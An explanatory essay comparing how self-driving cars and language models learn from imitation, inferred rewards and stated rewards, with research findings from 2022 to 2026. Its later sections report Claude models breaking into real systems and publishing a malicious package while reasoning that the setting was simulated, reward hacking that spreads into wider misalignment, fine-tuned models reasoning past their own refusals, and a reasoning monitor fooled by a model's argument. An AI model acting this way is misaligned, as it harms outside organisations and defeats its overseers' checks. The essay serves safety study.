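Suppose, for example, that a reward function subtracts 98 for entering a toll tunnel and adds 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the two cancel, since −98 + 0.98 × 100 = 0. A learner that assumes 0.98 therefore can't tell from behavior whether the reward contains this pair of terms or one a thousand times larger. If the correct factor is 0.99, each trip through the tunnel is worth −98 + 99 = 1, or 1,000 for the larger pair, so a machine that plans with the larger pair might drive through the tunnel repeatedly.

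This is a worst case. Nothing in the recordings would lead a learner to add a strange tunnel reward, and a learner that prefers small rewards would leave it out. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward is still among them. Their theorems show that IRL isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it usually fails.

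When an AI infers what people want from their behavior, assuming the right general kind of behavior seems to matter more than getting every parameter right. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) simulated an observer inferring a demonstrator's reward in a grid world, where the demonstrator was sometimes still learning the task. When the observer mistook a learning demonstrator for one that had finished learning, or the reverse, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%, little higher than before it had seen any behavior. When it correctly assumed that the demonstrator was learning and was wrong only about a detail of how, the probability often stayed above 20%.

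### What can be added to behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as reasonable behavior. One such assumption might be that people rarely try to achieve the opposite of what they want. This would rule out the last explanation in the driver's table, which no observation of the driver could do. It is difficult to find a small set of these assumptions that covers more than simple cases.

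A machine can also infer what people want by combining demonstrations with other evidence, such as corrections, written rewards and comparisons between two options. Developers later used such comparisons to train reward models for language models. Different kinds of evidence may have different errors, so using them together can reveal mistakes that a machine would miss with only one kind. But answering a question is also behavior, so interpreting the answer requires a model of how people answer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's reported values changed with the order of the questions.

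Russell would reply that the machine should stay uncertain about what people want, so that it asks before doing anything drastic. This works only if the machine gives some probability to the correct reward. If all its candidate rewards are wrong, more evidence can make it confident in one of them, and it will then stop asking. An engineer can add more candidates, but the machine will then need more answers and will hesitate more often.

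Engineers can also aim only for good behavior, as the driving teams did, without trying to infer people's true preferences. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is likewise about behavior, but it doesn't ensure that a system will do better than the demonstrator.

### Is copying people safer?

A machine that only imitates people might be safer than one that infers their preferences, since inferred preferences can go so badly wrong. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues this for the most extreme risk, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they had such control. A machine that took control and accepted human extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Training a machine to be harder to distinguish from people makes this outcome less likely.

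Cohen and Hutter also answer several counterarguments, including one they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that predicting people well requires choosing what to think about, and that some part of the system might make these choices in pursuit of accurate predictions and seize power over the world to get the resources for better ones. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices would never have affected anything outside the computation. A model of the world in which its choices have no outside effects would be simpler and would fit all its experience, so the part would have no reason to try to seize power. This reply depends on the assumption that trained systems favor simple models.

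Their main argument also requires the imitation to stay good in unfamiliar situations. Cars trained to imitate drivers have done things that no driver would do, such as waiting forever after a red light turned green. These cars failed because they were weak imitators. Poor copying is less likely to lead to a machine taking over the world, since that would require great skill at something its demonstrators never did. A stronger reason for doubt is that the argument compares the machine with one person. A company could run a million copies of a good imitator at once, and large groups of people have seized power over whole countries.

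The usual objection to imitation is that it limits what a machine can achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann note that engineers often prefer to learn a reward when a machine has to outperform people or work in a new environment. The limit may be less strict than this suggests, because a machine that imitates a person can work faster and never gets tired. A reader of the essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* commented that nobody knows how far from human behavior imitation can lead.

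Imitation can also reproduce an action without the reason for it. In the thought experiment where a network learned to brake when the brake light came on, the network might fail to brake for a pedestrian. This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's argument, which concerns only extinction.

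## 2022–2026: how far the lessons carry over to frontier language models

Companies that build language models both copy people and infer what they want. They train a single network by copying, then with an inferred objective, and increasingly with stated rewards as well. Experience with self-driving cars is useful to them only if these stages resemble their counterparts in driving closely enough to fail in similar ways.

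### Matching the methods

For a language model, the situation s is the text so far, and the action a is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. *Pretraining* on a huge collection of text maximizes the average of log π(a|s), the same formula Waymo's researchers used to clone steering and acceleration. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then maximizes the same average over example answers.

Next, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and RL trains the language model to score well on it. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so developers can use a stated reward instead. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write the objective for such tasks as

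E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a question, y is the model's answer, r is the reward and π₀ is the model before RL. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how large the penalty is for moving. Waymo's cloning term similarly kept its policy close to human driving.

| Stage of training | Counterpart in driving | Source of information |
|---|---|---|
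| Pretraining | Behavior cloning | Text by a great many people |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Behavior cloning | Example answers from people or other models |
| Reward model, then RL | Inferred objective | People's comparisons of answers |
| RL on checkable tasks | Stated reward | A program that checks answers |

The analogy is weakest for the reward model, because it learns from preferences rather than demonstrations. A preference shows which of two answers a person liked better, and both may be poor. The closest method in robotics is T-REX, which learned from ranked attempts. Comparisons can include bad answers that no careful person would write, so a reward model can learn directly that such answers are bad, whereas driving teams had to construct the bad alternatives themselves.

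Language models can also predict the immediate effect of an action more easily than cars or robots can. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this effect is known exactly, because each new token is added to the text. A model can therefore practice writing without a simulator. But knowing how the text will change doesn't help it predict what a reader will do with the answer, or what will happen when it runs programs and uses websites as an *agent*.

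Finally, the example answers used in fine-tuning often come from another model, and a program discards the wrong ones. This filtering means an explicit reward has already shaped the demonstrations, which makes it harder to compare imitation with RL.

### Does copying memorize while practice generalizes?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave this debate its slogan. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal computation. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training but had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right"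 in the test. Two more tests changed only the model's visual input.

| Test | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new commands | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards after training on black ones | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
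| Other cities after training in New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for new commands give the share of correct steps, not of completed routes. More SFT made the model worse in every row, and RL improved it, though only slightly with new card values.

During RL, a program checked each answer and the model could try again. RL improved the score on new card values by about 0.5 percentage points with one check per problem and by 6 points with ten, using the same amount of computation. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing that an answer was wrong and correcting it, which a model can't learn from recordings of correct answers.

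RL also depended on imitation. Without fine-tuning, the model wrote long, rambling responses, the software could not extract an answer to reward, and every RL run failed. When Chu and colleagues started from a model with too much fine-tuning, RL could not restore its performance under new rules. Knox and colleagues had similarly recommended starting RL for cars from a policy that already drives fairly well.

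*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure of SFT and traced it to models ignoring instructions that had never changed during training. One of the tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training examples always used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the instructions replaced these words with numbers or letters, the fine-tuned models solved no puzzles. The researchers then ran a test that asked for numbers but accepted only the old words. A Qwen model solved 93% of these puzzles, close to its usual 98%, so it could still solve them but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers.

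Using random words as commands in each training example raised success with new commands from zero to between 84% and 92%. Harder puzzles also required examples with written reasoning, known as *chain of thought*. With both changes, the Qwen model solved 97% to 100% of puzzles with new commands, compared with 55% to 76% for the RL version. On a larger grid with two boxes, it solved 40%, compared with 10% for the RL version.

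The comparison was somewhat unfair to RL. The fine-tuned models copied written reasoning from a model that RL had already trained on each task. The RL baseline was also weak, since the Llama version solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles. In a five-card version of the card game, Llama scored 37% with RL and 23% with the improved fine-tuning.

In an ordinary comparison on mathematics problems, RL learns from eight attempts per problem and SFT from one correct solution. Hou and colleagues instead gave SFT as many examples as RL had used, about 138,000, including some 98,000 attempts with wrong answers. SFT then did about as well as RL on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. When trained on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, it did better.

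Hou and colleagues' explanation resembles the long tail in driving. They had a model label the methods used in the solutions, and it found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger datasets contained more of the uncommon methods, and the fine-tuned models used these more often on new tasks. They also prove, for a very simple network, that SFT fails to generalize to problems that need a method too rare in the training data, while RL learns all the correct methods equally. Cloning reproduces how often each method appears in the training data, but a reward for correct answers is the same for rare and common methods.

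The stronger model's solutions alone were less useful as training data than solutions from an RL-trained version of the model being fine-tuned. The best demonstrations depend partly on what the learner can do. A loaded truck would have a similar problem if it copied a car's braking.

Short training can also make copying look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, it scored lower than before on some other tasks. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse. When they instead trained the 14-billion-parameter model on human-written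 solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, its programming score fell to 20.4%.

SFT can generalize when the examples are varied, numerous and good and the model is strong enough, so the slogan is wrong if taken literally, and coverage matters for language models as it did for cars. Developers can produce many such examples of mathematical reasoning by having a model try repeatedly and keeping the correct attempts, but nobody can do that for good advice about a family dispute. All of these comparisons used tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show whether copying or RL better transmits what people value.

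Ren and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can change behavior it wasn't meant to affect. After training on mathematics with long reasoning, their models answered harmful requests much more often. In 67.3% of responses to such requests, the reasoning included a justification for not refusing, such as that the request was "for educational purposes", compared with 6.3% before training. Training on the same problems and solutions without long reasoning raised the rate to 31.0%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including their own refusals.

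### Why judging can be easier to learn than doing

Swamy and colleagues, including Bagnell, compared copying with inferring objectives when both learn from the same human judgments. The task was to summarize internet posts, and the judgments were people's choices between pairs of summaries.

One method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the language model to make the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The other method fitted a reward model to the same choices. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both methods used the same starting model, optimizer and number of training steps, but the win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with the reward model, whether the training used all of the human choices or only part of them.

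This is puzzling because the reward model adds no information to the human choices, and the extra summaries contain no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods should produce the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same functions and training finds the optimum.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, a learner can judge a path through a maze by knowing only that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a cloned policy needs to know the right turn at every junction to walk the maze from any starting point. With limited data, the simple rule is easier to learn accurately, and RL can work out the turns from it.

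They tested this explanation on tasks where judging a summary is hardly easier than writing one. For two-word summaries, the reward model improved the result by about one percentage point at most. It also gave no improvement when the score counted how many words matched a reference summary in order. A model would need to know the reference to judge by that score, and if it knew the reference, it could write it out. A reward model much smaller than the language model also did nearly as well as one of equal size, as the explanation predicts.

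These results are good evidence for Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is the most succinct description of a task, with the added condition that the reward has to be simpler than the behavior. Avoiding collisions meets that condition, since a few lines can state it while the right steering depends on the whole scene. It is less clear that a request such as "give this person wise advice" does. The experiments also covered only one task and fairly small models, and used another AI model as the final judge.

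Swamy and colleagues doubt that the usual argument for DAgger applies directly to text. A car that drifts can steer back, but a language model can't erase a token it has written unless it can backtrack. Models that reason in writing can backtrack by noticing an error and starting again. Ren and colleagues found that correct answers contained more of this checking as training went on. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of RL to grow in longer tasks that require planning, but they did not test this.

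Other researchers have applied IRL more directly, by learning a reward from expert answers instead of comparisons. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward for the individual steps of an expert's reasoning, to address covariate shift in models trained by SFT. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model to write expert-like answers and a critic to distinguish them from the expert's, much as GAIL did for simulated robots. Neither approach needs a program that can check answers, which makes both attractive for open-ended tasks. However, a critic that recognizes experts' answers may be responding to their style as much as to their quality.

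### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still give a high score to a bad answer unlike any in its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how this problem develops as training pushes for higher scores. Asking people to judge so many answers would have been too expensive, so the study used one large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labeled the training data for smaller reward models, and the experimenters then optimized answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

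The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept improving. For RL, the fitted curve was

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the penalty weight above). With α = 3 and β = 1, for example, R is 4.6 at d = 2, peaks at 7.4 when d = 7.4, then falls to 6.2 at d = 12 and zero at d = 20.1. For any values of the constants, R returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Developers can't see this curve in practice because they have no gold score.

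The same thing happened without RL, when the software wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest score. DriveIRL chose paths in much the same way, but only from those its hand-written generator proposed. A language model can write almost anything, so its candidates include far stranger ways to earn a high score.

Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length, which can make answers look better than they are, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments found no clear rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data, so developers can't simply calculate how many more comparisons would make a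 given amount of training safe.

The robot that moved its spoon behind a person's head failed in the same way. This is one of the closest parallels between robotics and language models, because in both cases more competent optimization makes the result worse.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Stated rewards have their own loopholes. A program that checks code by running tests may accept code that detects the tests and does nothing useful. In driving, exploiting such a loophole usually doesn't affect other behavior. Sisask and colleagues, for example, did not report that the simulated cars that dodged red-light penalties became more aggressive elsewhere.

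Language models can behave differently. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that reward hacking during training had led to wider misalignment in a model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple, publicly available training environment, with results averaged over four or five RL runs per condition. Without countermeasures, a model that learned to hack the reward also scored worse on tests of other kinds of misalignment.

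Making the environment harder to hack was an effective remedy. So was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable in that setting, so that using it doesn't break a rule. Training the model beforehand on artificial documents, meant to give it a belief that would stop misalignment from spreading, did not work. The model's answers suggested that it had adopted the belief, but learning to hack still made it more misaligned.

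The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the meaning of the hack matters as well as the action. Pretraining text describes many people who cheat in one matter and deceive in others, so a model that learns to cheat may become more likely to act like such a person in general. *Shallow Beliefs* fits this explanation, since the artificial documents could teach the model a new association but not override an existing one. A steering network has no comparable knowledge of human characters.

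### Real systems treated as a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly and left them connected.

Anthropic had described the first three incidents in July as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and real systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic reran parts of the incident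 with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When shown each piece of evidence without the preceding history, separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognize it as real.

Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The faulty setup can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

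Driving engineers know that training conditions can differ from road conditions. NVIDIA's networks, for example, learned to steer using distortions that existed only in the simulator. But nothing in those networks represented the idea that a crash would not count because the road was simulated. A language model can represent that kind of idea and act on it, and in these incidents it gave the model a reason to finish the task.

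### Which remedies carry over

Four remedies helped in cars: practice with consequences, stated limits on top of imitation, an independent critic, and tests on hard cases. Practice carries over best where a program can judge the outcome. In experiments by Chu and colleagues, it improved performance under new rules, and it originally produced many of the good examples that SFT later copied. For personal or political advice, the consequences may appear months later, and no simulator reproduces them. Developers then have to use a reward model for practice, which works only up to the peak of the over-optimization curve. Practice with a faulty checker may also do more harm than in driving, since what a language model learns from it can affect its behavior elsewhere.

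Stated limits are harder to write for language models. A collision penalty needs only the distance between two objects, but a rule against entering computer systems without permission requires a judgment about who has given permission for what. In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

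Limits outside a model are also sturdier than those trained into it. Retraining a car's planner doesn't alter a separate safety filter, whereas the refusals in Ren and colleagues' models were part of the network and weakened when it learned mathematics. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the filters for its programming tools would have blocked two of them. It had switched off such safeguards for the tests, as is usual in cybersecurity evaluations. Properly cutting off internet access would have prevented all four incidents, much as Waymo avoided floods by keeping its cars off certain roads.

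A car that can't continue safely can usually stop, and an agent needs a way to stop too. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Waymo checks its driving with a separate critic and validation layer, and language-model developers use monitors in a similar way. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. But another type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A check for overlapping vehicles can't fail this way because it doesn't weigh arguments. The experiment with separate copies suggests showing the critic the evidence without the model's account of it, though a critic built from a similar model may still miss the same problems.

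The lesson about testing on hard cases probably carries over most directly. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Yet when it recreated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The behavior was rare mainly because the situation was rare, as with a car that drives well until something blocks its lane. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal this behavior because they had never combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

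Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did the same in about 30% of attempts. This apparent progress is hard to interpret because in every case the models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real network, or they might dismiss the evidence as Mythos 5 did. A simulated emergency can test a car's braking, but a language model may act differently depending on whether it believes the scene is real.

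### For and against the analogy

The analogy between cars and language models rests on shared training formulas and on several failures that have recurred in recognizable form. Cars trained to imitate drivers in one town and language models trained with one set of commands both did badly when something that had been constant in training changed. Robots and chatbots have both scored very well on a learned reward while doing worse at the task. Developers in both fields also moved from pure imitation to imitation combined with rewards. Language-model developers had their own reasons for this change, so it is partly independent evidence that imitation alone leaves something out.

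Unlike language models, self-driving cars have a narrow goal that nearly everyone shares. People may disagree about how assertively a car should merge, but not about whether it should hit a cyclist. With language models, people disagree about what counts as a good answer to a moral or political question, and some harms, such as misplaced trust, involve no accident to investigate. *Reward hacking* also has a wider scope in language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that it stops being a collection of local bugs when models work in open-ended settings and can reason about how they are being evaluated.

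Some of the differences favor language models. Pretraining covers far more situations than any fleet of cars has recorded, and models can explain a rule, ask a question or apply advice they have only read. A model trained to imitate human text may therefore handle an unfamiliar request much better than a car trained to imitate human steering handles a mattress on the highway. The poor record of early imitation-trained cars is only weak evidence that imitation must fail in language.

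More competent systems fail differently, however. When a car trained to imitate human drivers never restarts at a green light, the failure is easy to notice. In the cybersecurity incidents, the models worked skillfully for 10 to 34 hours on tasks they should have abandoned. The closest precedents in robotics are machines that optimized a wrong or incomplete objective well, but most of those were laboratory systems whose designers could inspect the true reward. The long public record of self-driving cars contains much less evidence about that kind of failure.
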